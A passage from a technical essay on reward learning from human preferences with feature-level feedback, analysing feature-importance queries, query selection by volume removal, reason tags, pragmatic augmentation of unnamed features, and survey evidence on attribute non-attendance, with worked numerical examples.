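3. Train a model at each of several values, such as 0, 1/(n + 1) for n features, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and repeat each one with different random seeds. Keep the weight on the example loss at 1 and multiply the feature loss by β/(1 − β). Otherwise a higher β also shrinks the example loss's training steps, and the test partly measures the learning rate.
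4. Score every model by its example loss on the held-out pairs. The joint loss won't work as a score, because its definition changes with β.
5. Keep 0.5 unless another value wins by more than the variation between seeds. If 0 wins clearly, the feature answers are not helping.

Choosing β using held-out comparisons requires data that may not exist. With 100 held-out comparisons and an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, which could easily hide the difference between two values of β. Feature questions are most attractive when comparisons are scarce, which is also when the fewest can be set aside. In Peng and colleagues' user study, each person answered only five queries per reward function. A developer with so little data per user would have to pool many users and choose one β for all of them.

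The held-out pairs may also be too similar to the training pairs. If nearly every green mushroom smells pleasant, a model that wrongly attributes the choices to smell will predict the held-out choices almost as well as one that correctly attributes them to colour. The feature answers would have corrected that mistake, but the held-out score would barely improve. Some held-out pairs should therefore separate features that usually occur together, like the green, stinky mushroom and the brown, pleasant one in the first section.

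Tuning also treats the overall choices as correct. Someone booking a flight may miss a long stopover when choosing between two itineraries but notice it when asked about stopovers directly. If many people do this, tuning will lower β to match their oversights.

Finally, the β that best predicts choices may not be the best one for the model's intended use. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a reward model's calibration (whether events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time) and its effect on the system trained with it, as well as its accuracy on held-out pairs. When Driss and colleagues used reward models to rank language models, tuning the data weights for held-out Bradley–Terry loss raised the correlation with the ranking based on people's votes from 0.541 to 0.565. Tuning them for the ranking itself raised it to 0.625.

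## What if users are asked which feature mattered most?

Each answer to a feature comparison covers one feature. Basu and colleagues instead asked users which feature was most responsible for their preference between the two examples. The answer gives direct information about the feature weights. Peng and colleagues' feature loss, taken literally, doesn't train those weights, so they are learned only from the example comparisons.

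The question is still about two concrete options. This helps because, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, people struggle to state their true weights but can judge the behaviour that a set of weights produces. The paper cites Basu and colleagues' work as evidence of more efficient learning.

### A likelihood for the answer

Basu and colleagues' learner has a *belief*, meaning a probability for each possible set of weights θ. The features are fixed measurements, such as speed, added up over a drive, so θ is the only unknown. After each answer the learner applies Bayes' rule:

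new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(answer, given θ).

The last factor is the likelihood, the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer. For the choice between two drives, it is the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise coefficient κ. For the feature-importance query, write cᵢ for the contribution of feature i to A's lead, which is θᵢ times the difference between A and B on that feature. Then

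P(person names feature i) = exp(κ|cᵢ|) / (exp(κ|c₁|) + … + exp(κ|cₙ|)).

This function is called a softmax. The person is most likely to name the feature with the largest contribution in either direction, and a higher κ makes that more certain. Someone who cares mainly about speed should still name another feature if both drives are equally fast.

The published formula takes the absolute value of the feature difference but not of the weight, so it predicts that a person who hated speed would almost never name it. But the formula that Basu and colleagues fitted to their pilot data takes the absolute value of the whole product, as above.

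The likelihood of both answers together is the product of their separate likelihoods, so the model allows a person to choose the wrong drive by mistake and still name the right feature.

### Three possible drivers

Suppose drive A is faster than drive B by 1 unit, leaves 0.5 units more distance to other cars, and is 0.5 units worse at staying in the centre of its lane. The learner assigns a probability of one third to each of three sets of weights, and κ is 1 for both questions. The person chooses A and names speed as the feature that mattered most.

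| Weights (speed, distance, lane) | Contributions to A's lead | Chance of choosing A | Chance of naming speed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 | 2, 0.5, −1 | 82% | 63% | 51% |
| 0, 4, 1 | 0, 2, −0.5 | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| −2, 1, 2 | −2, 0.5, −1 | 8% | 63% | 5% |

Dividing each product by their sum gives the new belief:

| Weights | Before | After the choice alone | After the named feature alone | After both |
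|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 (likes speed) | 33% | 48% | 46% | 80% |
| 0, 4, 1 (likes distance) | 33% | 48% | 7% | 13% |
| −2, 1, 2 (dislikes speed) | 33% | 4% | 46% | 7% |

We need both answers to identify the first driver. A leads by 1.5 for both the first and second drivers, so we can't tell them apart by their choice. We also can't tell the first driver from the third by the named feature alone, because speed matters equally to both, though in opposite directions.

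### Relative size without direction

A feature comparison on speed would have separated the first driver from the third better than from the second. If the chance of preferring A's speed follows the Bradley–Terry model with θ included, it is 88% for the first driver, 50% for the second and 12% for the third. A preference for A's speed therefore favours the first driver over the third by a factor of 7.4, but over the second by only 1.8. Naming speed as the feature that mattered most favours the first driver over the second by a factor of 6.3, but doesn't distinguish the first from the third.

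If people make no errors, each importance answer gives a set of inequalities between the sizes of the weights. If speed differs by 1 and distance by 0.5, naming speed implies that the speed weight is more than half the size of the distance weight. If the person also names speed on a pair where distance differs three times as much as speed, the speed weight must be more than three times as large as the distance weight. With seven features, one answer gives six such inequalities. Error-free feature comparisons give no such ratios, however many the person answers.

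The formula ignores whether a feature counted for or against the chosen option. Suppose the contributions to A's lead are −2 for speed, 1.5 for distance and 1.5 for lane position. A wins by 1, and the formula makes speed the most likely answer even though it counted against A. Most people asked why they chose A would presumably name something they liked about it.

Basu and colleagues mention an alternative in which the person names only a feature whose contribution agrees with the choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used a soft version of this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* to simulate people's reasons for preferring one robot movement to another. They kept the softmax but replaced the size of each contribution with its signed value, which is positive when the feature favours the preferred movement. In the example above, this would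 raise the belief in the first driver from 80% to 87% and lower the belief in the third to under 1%.

The mushroom example in the first section also used the signed reading, which left 11 candidates after the forager named colour. Comparing sizes alone would have left 9, all with a positive weight on colour, so the overall choice was enough to determine the direction in this example.

### Choosing pairs by expected volume removed

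Basu and colleagues' learner also selects which pair to show next. It uses the selection rule from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which applied the rule to ordinary comparisons between drives.

When the learner multiplies its beliefs by the likelihood of an answer, the probabilities add up to less than 1 until it rescales them. The drop in their total before rescaling is the *volume removed*. Averaged over the three drivers, the chance of the answer "A, because of speed" is 21%, so that answer removes 79% of the volume.

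The learner doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages the volume removed over all the possible answers, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The average simplifies to

expected volume removed = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²),

where p₁ to p_K are the chances of the K possible answers under the current belief. Choosing one of two drives and naming one of three features gives six possible answers, and the example pair scores 0.81. With the choice alone, it scores 0.49. The learner picks the pair with the highest score.

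This rule has a flaw, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved for comparisons: two identical options get the highest possible score. The same holds for the combined query. If A and B are the same drive, all six answers are equally likely, and the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. That beats the useful pair above, although the answer would teach the learner nothing. The score is high whenever answers are hard to predict, whether because the learner doesn't know the person's weights or because the person is guessing. (Selection by information gain separates the two.)

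Bıyık and colleagues argue that the rule works in practice because the search for the best pair usually stops at another pair before reaching it. Basu and colleagues limited the problem differently, by letting the learner pick pairs only from a fixed pool.

### The driving simulations

The pool held 7,000 queries, built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic environments. Each drive was the best under some reward function, so choosing between two drives amounted to choosing between two reward functions. The researchers threw out reward functions that, for example, gave the car an incentive to crash.

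They simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights on the seven driving features, and let each learner ask up to 40 queries. One learner asked only for comparisons, while the other also asked which feature mattered most. With users who never made mistakes, the second learner did significantly better on all four measures, though not equally clearly. The F statistic, which sets the difference between the methods against the remaining variation, was:

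- 374 for the probability given to the true weights;
- 34 for the total probability of weights close to the true ones;
- 10 for regret, the true reward lost by driving according to the learned weights;
- 4.9 for how well the single most probable set of weights lined up with the true set.

So the extra answers concentrated the learner's belief on the right weights much more than they improved its best guess. The last two measures are more practical because a car needs only one set of weights to drive.

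The advantage remained with noisy users, in 100 runs for each set of true weights. The researchers also tried users who were better or worse at naming features than the learner assumed. Even when the simulated users named features at random, the learner did about as well as with comparisons alone. But the users in that test made no errors when choosing between drives, which may have made up for their bad feature answers.

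### Did feature questions make comparisons easier?

Basu and colleagues were surprised that the noise coefficient for comparisons in their small pilot was much higher with feature questions (5.65) than without them (1.6). They attribute this to the two learners selecting different pairs of drives. The learner that asked about features picked drives that differed slightly on only a few features, because a feature answer is more useful there, and such drives may be easier to compare. Most users also believed the feature questions had helped them compare.

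A higher κ doesn't by itself mean that people made fewer mistakes, however, because κ multiplies the difference in reward between the two drives. At a κ of 1.6, a person picks the better drive 83% of the time if the rewards differ by 1. At a κ of 5.65, a difference of 0.28 is enough for the same 83%. If the second learner's pairs were about three and a half times closer in reward, people would have made just as many mistakes on them. The paper reports the coefficients but no error rates, so we can't tell from the pilot whether people made fewer mistakes.

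The simulations with noisy users gave the two learners different comparison noise to match the pilot. The published values are 5 and 2, but the higher one is labeled as the comparison-only learner's, which is the reverse of the pilot. The labels were probably swapped by mistake. If so, part of the feature-query learner's advantage in these simulations comes from more reliable comparisons. The test with perfect users doesn't have this problem.

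### Letting people say "I don't know"

When several features contribute about equally, naming the most important one is close to guessing. Basu and colleagues therefore let simulated users skip the feature question, and the learner then used only their choice between the drives. A user skipped if the formula gave all seven features nearly the same chance, between about 8% and 21% each.

Skipping helped in a test with one set of true weights, averaged over 100 runs of 40 queries. The probability of the true weights rose from 0.012 to 0.016, and the total probability of weights close to them rose from 0.6 to 0.8 or 0.9 (the paper gives both figures).

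The researchers then made the selection rule account for skipped feature questions, so that the learner could avoid pairs likely to produce them. The two figures fell to 0.003 and 0.23, about as bad as asking no feature questions, although the change should have improved them further. The researchers suspected that the volume-removed measure worked badly with this model of the user.

Bıyık and colleagues' theorem suggests how accounting for skips could make the rule do worse. A choice between two drives can score at most 0.5, while a choice plus one of seven features can score up to 0.93. Counting an expected skip as a choice alone therefore lowers the scores of pairs on which the features contribute almost equally. The highest scores may then go to pairs just outside the skipping range, where people answer but are still mostly guessing. This can't fully explain the result, because the original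 rule also favours unpredictable answers and did better. Basu and colleagues didn't test an explanation, and all of these figures come from a single set of true weights.

A skip could also be evidence, since the features' contributions are probably similar in size when someone can't say which mattered most. Basu and colleagues' learner doesn't use this information. Bıyık and colleagues treated "About Equal" as a third possible answer to a comparison, with its own likelihood. At their setting, simulated users gave this answer 46% of the time when the options were identical. Adding the answer improved learning under the volume-removed rule, partly because identical options no longer had the top score.

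### Ten drivers

In the main user study, ten students with at least a year of driving experience each answered 20 comparisons and 20 combined queries. They could skip feature questions. The researchers learned two reward functions for each person, one from each type of query, and computed the best drive under each function in ten new environments. Participants preferred the drive learned from combined queries 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety with efficiency.

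The 74% represents 74 out of 100 choices if everyone chose in every environment, but all ten choices by one person depend on the same two learned reward functions, so the effective sample size is closer to ten than to a hundred. The two methods also had the same number of queries but different numbers of answers, since 20 combined queries can produce 40 answers. Because each method selected its own pairs, the 74% reflects the choice of pairs as well as the answers about features. The result is good evidence for the combined method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the importance question contributed.

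### Do people know which feature decided their choice?

The likelihood assumes that people can tell, at least roughly, which feature mattered most. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether they can. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between options with nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rental homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

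These results are encouraging for importance queries, with two reservations. First, people reported their weights over a whole series of choices, and it may be harder to say what decided a single one. Second, only 40% of participants fitted the standard model, in which people add up weighted attributes. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. Someone who does that can easily name the attribute, but a softmax over weighted differences doesn't correctly describe how they chose.

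The feature a user names may also differ from the one the learner measures. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people's ratings of chatbot responses and found that people's stated reasons for their choices reflected the qualities they perceived more than features computed from the text. If a user says they chose a response because it was factual, a learner that puts its own measure of factuality into the formula may infer the wrong weights.

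### Reason tags through a separate head

Nayak and colleagues asked the importance question to train a neural reward model, but did not use Basu and colleagues' likelihood. People watched pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot, picked the better clip and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The data set has 350 such queries, 90% of which were used for training.

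The network has a shared encoder, which turns measurements such as the distance to the nearest obstacle into an internal representation. One output layer, or head, uses this representation to compute the reward, and another uses it to predict which tags the person ticked for the preferred clip. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, plus 0.2 times the error on the tags, plus a small regularisation term that penalises large or rapidly changing rewards.

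The tag loss has no gradient on the reward head, so a tag can affect the reward only by changing the encoder. If the encoder is frozen, tags have no effect on the reward. Suppose one unit of the encoder tracks obstacle clearance, and the tag head uses it to predict "safe clearance". When a person ticks that tag, training may raise the unit's value from 0.2 to 0.7. If the reward head gives the unit a weight of 1, the clip's reward rises by 0.5. If the weight is 0, the reward doesn't change, and if it is −1, the reward falls by 0.5, even though the person praised the clip for its clearance. Only the preference loss can correct that weight.

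In Basu and colleagues' model, by contrast, naming speed immediately makes large speed weights more probable. Nayak and colleagues' tag head also receives only the preferred clip as input. "Safe clearance" is a reason for choosing one clip over another, so the safer of two dangerous clips can receive that tag, but the head has to predict it without information about the other clip. The tags can still encourage the encoder to represent properties that people talk about, which may make a good reward easier to learn. This can help less here than with camera images, because the inputs are already measurements such as progress and clearance.

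### What the ablation shows

In the headline result, the robot's success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, but the lower figure is for a policy trained without any human reward, so the difference combines the effects of the preferences, the tags and the regularisation. The ablation is more useful because it trains reward models with and without each part. In the table, the human-reward weight is the strength of the learned reward relative to the task's own reward during robot training.

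| Human-reward weight | Regularisation | Success, without → with tags | Obstacle clearance, without → with tags | Blind preference rate, without → with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 66.7% → 73.3% | 1.82 → 1.90 | 33% → 65% |
| 0.1 | Yes | 75.0% → 78.3% | 1.80 → 1.99 | 68% → 67% |
| 0.2 | No | 65.0% → 68.3% | 1.78 → 2.01 | 23% → 67% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 81.7% → 73.3% | 2.05 → 2.18 | 82% → 80% |

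Tags raised the success rate in three comparisons and lowered it in the fourth, for an average gain of about one percentage point. Each method had 30 test runs, so one extra success adds 3.3 points. Tags increased obstacle clearance in all four comparisons, which makes sense if people often ticked "safe clearance". These increases were smaller than the variation between runs at a human-reward weight of 0.1, but larger at 0.2.

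The last column comes from three annotators, who compared the robot's paths without knowing which method produced them. The tags made a large difference without regularisation but none with it. The regularisation term contains no information about people's reasons, so the tags may have helped mainly by keeping the reward model from overfitting its 315 training pairs. Training on shuffled tags would test this, because if they helped just as much as the real ones, the tags' content couldn't be the cause.

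### Building the reason into the reward

Hwang and colleagues compared an auxiliary reason loss with a method that builds the reason into the reward. Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and every preference came with the correct reason, "the cube is larger". During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour, so a reward model could succeed by learning the colour instead of the size. The researchers then swapped the colours.

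For the auxiliary version, Hwang and colleagues adapted Peng and colleagues' method by adding a second Bradley–Terry loss on a score for the stated reason. This loss again affects the reward only through the shared encoder. When they trained on two tasks, accuracy on picking up the right cube after the swap was 60% without reasons, 62% with the auxiliary loss and 82% with the built-in method. They conclude that an auxiliary loss is not enough, although it did better in their largest test with camera images. In that test, accuracy averaged over four tasks was 70.5% without reasons, 89% with the auxiliary loss and 98.5% with the built-in method.

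The built-in method splits the representation of each movement into a part that lies along the stated reason and a remainder. It trains the first part to explain the preference, and its stricter version also trains the remainder to give both movements the same reward. Without this second requirement, average accuracy after the colour swap in the two-task test fell from 87% to 73%, barely above the 71% that the model reached with no reasons. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the model to treat whatever the person had not mentioned as neutral.

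## What can be inferred from features a user does not mention?

Treating unmentioned features as neutral was safe in the cube experiment because the stated reason was always complete. Real users may leave out features that affected their choice. If a forager prefers mushroom A and names its colour and shape as important, Peng and colleagues still infer that the other four features didn't matter to that choice. They use this inference to create extra training pairs, a step known as pragmatic augmentation.

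### Why an omission can be informative

The inference goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, speakers should give as much information as is required but no more (his maxim of Quantity) and be relevant (his maxim of Relation). A cooperative forager would have mentioned smell if it had mattered, so a listener can take the omission as a sign that smell didn't matter.

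The Rational Speech Acts framework expresses this reasoning in probabilities. As Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) describe it in *How to talk so AI will learn*, a literal listener considers only what the words mean, and a speaker chooses words that would give that listener an accurate picture. A pragmatic listener then works backwards from the words to what the speaker probably meant. A pragmatic listener who hears "I ate some of the cookies" infers that some are probably left, because a speaker who had eaten them all could have said so.

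Suppose a listener knows that colour mattered to the forager and thinks there is a 50% chance that smell did too. The forager can say "colour" or "colour and smell". If smell mattered, the longer answer would make a literal listener certain that it did, while the shorter one would leave the chance at 50%. A forager who chooses between the answers in proportion to those probabilities gives the longer one two-thirds of the time. If smell didn't matter, the longer answer would be false, so the forager always says "colour". By Bayes' rule, hearing only "colour" lowers the chance that smell mattered from 50% to 25%.

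That figure depends on the speaker. If hurried users fail to mention smell two-thirds of the time when it matters to them, the chance that it mattered to a user who didn't mention it falls only to 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists as a problem for theories like Grice's that speakers often have other goals. A paid annotator, for example, may mainly want to finish. Pragmatic augmentation treats this chance as zero.

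The question also has to invite a full list. Peng and colleagues ask which features were important, so leaving one out can suggest that it wasn't. Basu and colleagues let users name only one feature, so an answer shows that the others mattered less, but not that they were unimportant.

### Speakers as teachers

Sumers and colleagues assume that a speaker wants to improve the listener's future choices, not just explain a past one. In their mushroom task, a guide can give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or a description, such as how good or bad blue mushrooms are. The best advice depends on the *horizon*, the number of choices the listener will make after hearing it.

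A teacher may name a feature because it will be useful later and leave out one that decided the present choice, so omissions are harder to interpret. In one simulation with a long horizon, the best description was about green mushrooms, although the colour green was irrelevant to the mushrooms then on offer.

The researchers tested their models on advice from 99 people, who each advised 28 imaginary tourists. They scored each listener model by the average reward it would earn in future mushroom patches. A literal listener scored 0.79, and a pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon from the advice scored 0.94. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon scored 0.83 and 0.91, so a wrong assumption about the speaker reduced the benefit of pragmatic inference.

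However, the gains came mainly from instructions. Reading descriptions pragmatically added less, and descriptions are closer to what Peng and colleagues collect. Also, each guide could describe only one feature at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what people mean when they leave out features they could have mentioned.

### The augmentation algorithm

For each pair, Peng and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

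1. The user chooses an option and describes which features were important.
2. The learner marks every other feature as irrelevant to this choice.
3. For each possible subset of the marked features, the learner copies the two options and swaps their values on that subset.
4. It adds each new pair to the training data with the user's original preference.

Take mushroom A (green, round, pleasant-smelling) and mushroom B (brown, flat, stinky) again. If the forager prefers A and names only colour, the algorithm creates three pairs:

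| Features swapped | New version of A, labelled "better" | New version of B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | green, flat, pleasant | brown, round, stinky |
| Smell | green, round, stinky | brown, flat, pleasant |
| Shape and smell | green, flat, stinky | brown, round, pleasant |

The second row is the pair C and D from the first section, where the learner had to ask the forager about them. Here, the learner gets the label "C is better" without asking. Of the 53 sets of weights that fit the original answer, only 6 fit all four labels.

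If a user names two of the six features, the other four can be swapped between the two mushrooms in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways. Naming one feature produces up to 31 new pairs, naming three produces up to 7, and naming all six produces none. These are maximums because swapping a value that both mushrooms share changes nothing. Two random mushrooms with two named features produce about 6.7 different new pairs on average.

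Some swaps make no sense. The flight-booking task has separate features for the number of stops and the longest stop, so swapping only the first can create a non-stop flight with a three-hour stopover. It also has a yes-or-no feature for each airline, and swapping one of these can create a flight with two airlines or none. Swapping is harder still for text, because changing a single value cannot exchange the toxicity of two answers.

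### Irrelevant here, or irrelevant in general?

When a forager comparing two mushrooms doesn't mention smell, they may mean that smell never matters, or only that it didn't matter for this pair. Peng and colleagues considered a version of the algorithm for each interpretation.

In the general version, the unnamed features can take any value. With four unnamed features and three values for each, every mushroom has 81 possible forms, so one answer produces 6,560 new pairs. In the specific version, the learner swaps only values that appear in the pair the user saw, which gives the 15 new pairs above. The researchers chose the specific version because it is more cautious, but they didn't compare the two.

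The difference matters for features such as price. Someone choosing between flights at $200 and $205 may not mention price because $5 is trivial. The general version would also create a pair in which the preferred flight costs $900 and is still labeled better than the other at $200. The specific version would only swap the $200 and $205 prices.

However, training can undo some of this caution. If price has a single coefficient, the model can score $200 and $205 equally only by lowering that coefficient, which affects every price. But small differences have little effect, because the pressure on the coefficient grows roughly with the square of the difference, so a $5 gap has about a hundredth of the effect of a $50 gap.

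For smell, the model could move the rewards for "pleasant" and "stinky" closer together without changing the reward for "neutral". It could also lower the feature weight on smell, which would shrink the differences between all three.

### What the new pairs teach a linear model

Suppose the user prefers A. Let N be the model's total lead for A on the named features, and u its lead for A on one unnamed feature, both after multiplying by the feature weights. A's total lead is N + u in the original pair. Swapping the unnamed values reverses that feature's contribution, so the lead in the new pair is N − u. Both pairs have the same label, so their combined loss is

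−log σ(N + u) − log σ(N − u).

This loss is *even*, because changing the sign of u only exchanges the two terms. It is also *convex*, meaning that its value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Since u and −u have the same loss and zero lies halfway between them, no value of u gives a lower loss than u = 0. With several unnamed features, the loss is likewise lowest when they all contribute nothing, because the original pair and all the swaps together include every combination of signs.

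With N fixed at 1, the loss is 0.63 at u = 0, 0.82 at u = 1 and 1.36 at u = 2. At u = 1, the original pair pushes u up with a gradient of size 0.12, but the swapped pair pushes it down with a gradient of size 0.50.

The pull weakens as the model becomes more confident about the named features. For small u, it is less than a quarter as strong at N = 3 as at N = 1. At N = 3, the model already predicts both labels well, so training gains little by removing what remains of the unnamed feature.

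Feature comparisons show which value of a feature a user prefers, but not how strong that preference is. When a user doesn't mention a feature, the omission suggests that the preference is weak, so augmentation based on omissions can complement the comparisons. For example, if the feature loss doesn't train the feature weights, augmentation can lower the weight on smell while preserving the order of the smells.

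The extra pairs also increase the share of the joint loss that comes from whole-option choices. If the user names two of six features, one answer can become 16 comparisons, including the original. At β = 0.5, if the new pairs carry no feature labels, whole-option choices then make up 73% of the joint loss before training, up from 14%. All 16 comparisons come from one answer, so if the user clicked the wrong mushroom, training repeats the mistake 16 times. Dividing the answer's weight among the comparisons would prevent this.

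### When is a swapped label true?

Let N be A's *true* advantage on the named features and U its total true advantage on the unnamed ones. The user prefers A, so N + U is positive. Swapping all the unnamed features changes A's advantage to N − U, so the user still prefers A only if N is greater than U.

The algorithm also swaps smaller subsets, which requires a stricter condition. In the worst case, it swaps exactly the unnamed features that favoured A, so that every unnamed feature then favours B. All the labels are correct only if N is greater than the sum of the absolute values of the unnamed contributions.

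The forager with weights of 2 for colour, −1 for shape and 1 for smell fails this test if they name only colour. The contributions of shape and smell cancel, so U is 0 and swapping both features is safe. But swapping smell alone produces C and D, which this forager likes equally, so the label "C is better" is wrong. That label helps rule out the forager's actual weights, which are not among the 6 remaining sets.

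Small advantages that the user doesn't name can also add up to more than the named ones. Suppose A has an advantage of 1 on colour, 1 on shape and 0.6 on each of the other four features. If the user names the two largest, the named advantages total N = 2 and the unnamed ones total U = 2.4.

| Unnamed features swapped | Number of pairs | A's true lead | Chance that the user would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
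| None | 1 | 4.4 | 99% |
| One | 4 | 3.2 | 96% |
| Two | 6 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Three | 4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| All four | 1 | −0.4 | 40% |

Only the last of the 15 new labels is false, but the data as a whole are misleading. The user's chance of choosing A would fall as more features changed sides, and a learner could use that fall to tell that those features matter. Copying one label to every pair hides the fall. If the user then compares two mushrooms that match in colour and shape but have the same four smaller differences as before, a model trained only on these pairs predicts 50%, while the true figure is 92%.

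True labels therefore do not guarantee a correct reward. The model also needs comparisons in which smell or texture makes a difference, and the augmented pairs can outnumber those comparisons.

Peng and colleagues' simulated users named every reward-relevant feature and no others, so U was always zero and every new label was true. People in the user study could look up which features counted in the reward functions the researchers supplied. Neither test shows whether people reliably name everything that matters to them.

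Misreading a description can also produce false labels. For the flights, Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn each description into eight yes-or-no entries, one per feature. If GPT-4 misses a feature that the person named, the algorithm swaps that feature and trains its contribution towards zero, whereas wrongly adding a feature only results in fewer new pairs. A cautious system would therefore count doubtful features as named.

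### Do people ignore what they say they ignore?

Economists and transport researchers have long studied a similar question with surveys in which people choose between options with several attributes. Some respondents later say they ignored an attribute, which researchers call *attribute non-attendance*. Saying "I ignored the price" is a stronger statement than not mentioning the price, so these surveys should be a fairly easy test for Peng and colleagues' assumption.

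*Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies* (Hess and Hensher, 2010) analysed the route choices of 205 drivers in Sydney. Each driver made 16 choices between their current route and two alternatives, then said which of five attributes they had ignored. Hess and Hensher estimated each attribute's weight separately for drivers who said they had ignored it and for those who didn't. They also used the choices to infer which attributes each driver had ignored.

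| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Their weight on it, relative to other drivers' | Appeared to ignore it, judging by choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 12.7% | 116% | 15.6% |
| Time in slow traffic | 15.6% | 58% | 2.4% |
| Running costs | 28.8% | 44% | 5.4% |
| Tolls | 8.8% | 39% | 2.0% |
| Variation in travel time | 29.8% | 209% | 29.3% |

If drivers had ignored the attributes they said they ignored, the weights in the third column would be zero. All five were significantly different from zero. The two figures above 100% may be due to chance, but the other three show that drivers gave the attribute less weight rather than ignoring it.

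The last column doesn't identify the same people as the second. Of the 59 drivers who said they had ignored running costs, 52 appeared to have taken them into account. None of the 32 who said they had ignored slow traffic appeared to have done so. Hess and Hensher acknowledge that the cut-off for "appeared to ignore" was somewhat arbitrary, so the exact shares are less reliable than the mismatch.

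Inferring non-attendance from choices can overestimate it. In *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026) cite a review of 32 articles in which, on average, 42% of people ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30% ignored cost. But many statistical models allow only two weights for an attribute, zero and one other value. In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) argue that such models count people who give an attribute little weight as ignoring it. When they let the non-zero weights vary between people in three data sets, the estimated share of people ignoring an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero.

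Augmentation can produce a false label if unnamed features have a low weight rather than none. Suppose a user names two of six features, and mushroom A is better than mushroom B by the same amount on all six. Each named feature contributes 1 to A's advantage, so together they contribute 2. Augmentation then swaps the two mushrooms' values on the four unnamed features. If those features keep 44% of the normal weight, as running costs did, they contribute 1.76 in total, and the user still prefers A after the swap. At 58%, the figure for slow traffic, they contribute 2.32, and the swap reverses the preference.

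Giving the swapped pairs less weight would allow for this. In the earlier example with one unnamed feature and N fixed at 1, halving the weight of the swapped pair moves the minimum of the loss from u = 0 to about u = 0.48, so the unnamed feature keeps about half the influence of the named one. The right weight would vary with the task, so a developer would have to tune it, like β, on held-out choices.

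### Asking after every choice

It matters when people are asked which features they ignored. In *Comparing Serial, and Choice Task Stated and Inferred Attribute Non-Attendance Methods*, by Caputo, Van Loo and colleagues, 601 people in Belgium chose between chicken breasts that differed in price and in labels for organic farming, animal welfare, free-range farming and carbon footprint. After all eight choices, the researchers asked 344 of them what they had ignored. They asked the other 257 after every choice.

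Among people asked at the end, most of the attributes they said they had ignored still had a significant effect on their choices. Among those asked after every choice, only three of the nine estimated effects of "ignored" attributes were significant, those of price and the two organic labels. A non-significant effect isn't necessarily zero, but a model that set all the "ignored" effects to zero also fitted this group better than one that estimated them. For the group asked at the end, estimating the effects gave the better fit.

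People also changed what they ignored from choice to choice. Depending on the attribute, between 32% and 70% of those asked after every choice said they had ignored it in some choices but not in others. This supports Peng and colleagues' decisions to ask about each pair separately and to treat an unnamed feature as irrelevant only for the values in that pair. A single description of someone's preferences, applied to all their choices, would be a weaker basis for augmentation.

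### Using a language model to decide what is irrelevant

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. A person shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug and adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot's state consists of 19 numbers giving the positions and rotations of the arm and the objects around it. GPT-4o uses the instruction to produce a *mask*, which marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

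The mask can include features the person didn't mention. For example, staying away from the laptop depends on the positions of both the robot's hand and the laptop, so an accurate mask keeps both. Treating every unmentioned feature as irrelevant would discard the hand's position.

During training, the method adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

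total loss = demonstration loss + λ × average change in reward.

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike augmentation, this method needs no new preference labels. It works with both a linear reward and the neural network the researchers used. In a linear model, the average change would be half the size of the irrelevant number's coefficient. The penalty would therefore pull that coefficient towards zero at a constant rate, whereas the pull from augmentation fades as N grows.

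Masked IRL compares this penalty with setting the irrelevant numbers to zero, which prevents the model from recovering if the mask is wrong. With masks from GPT-4o, setting the numbers to zero worked poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still helped. Masked IRL picked the better of two movements up to 15% more often than a model that received the instruction only as an extra input. That model needed up to 4.7 times as much data to do as well.

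Vague instructions are a harder test, because people then leave out things that do matter. "Stay away" doesn't say from what. The researchers had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path and suggest a clearer instruction, which was right 76.4% of the time. They then checked the masks:

| Instruction | Share of truly relevant numbers kept | Share of kept numbers that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
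| Clear | 100% | 79% |
| Vague | 91% | 53% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 88% | 71% |

Clarifying the instructions removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks, but it didn't reduce the more harmful error of discarding relevant ones. With clear instructions, GPT-4o never discarded a relevant number, although this test used only six simple preferences, each about a single object.

Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot, covering 50 preferences. Perfect masks reduced regret (the reward lost by choosing a worse movement) by 59.4% compared with the model that only received the instruction as input. GPT-4o's masks reduced it by 44.8%, so most of the benefit remained despite the language model's mistakes.

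## When is a feature comparison informative?

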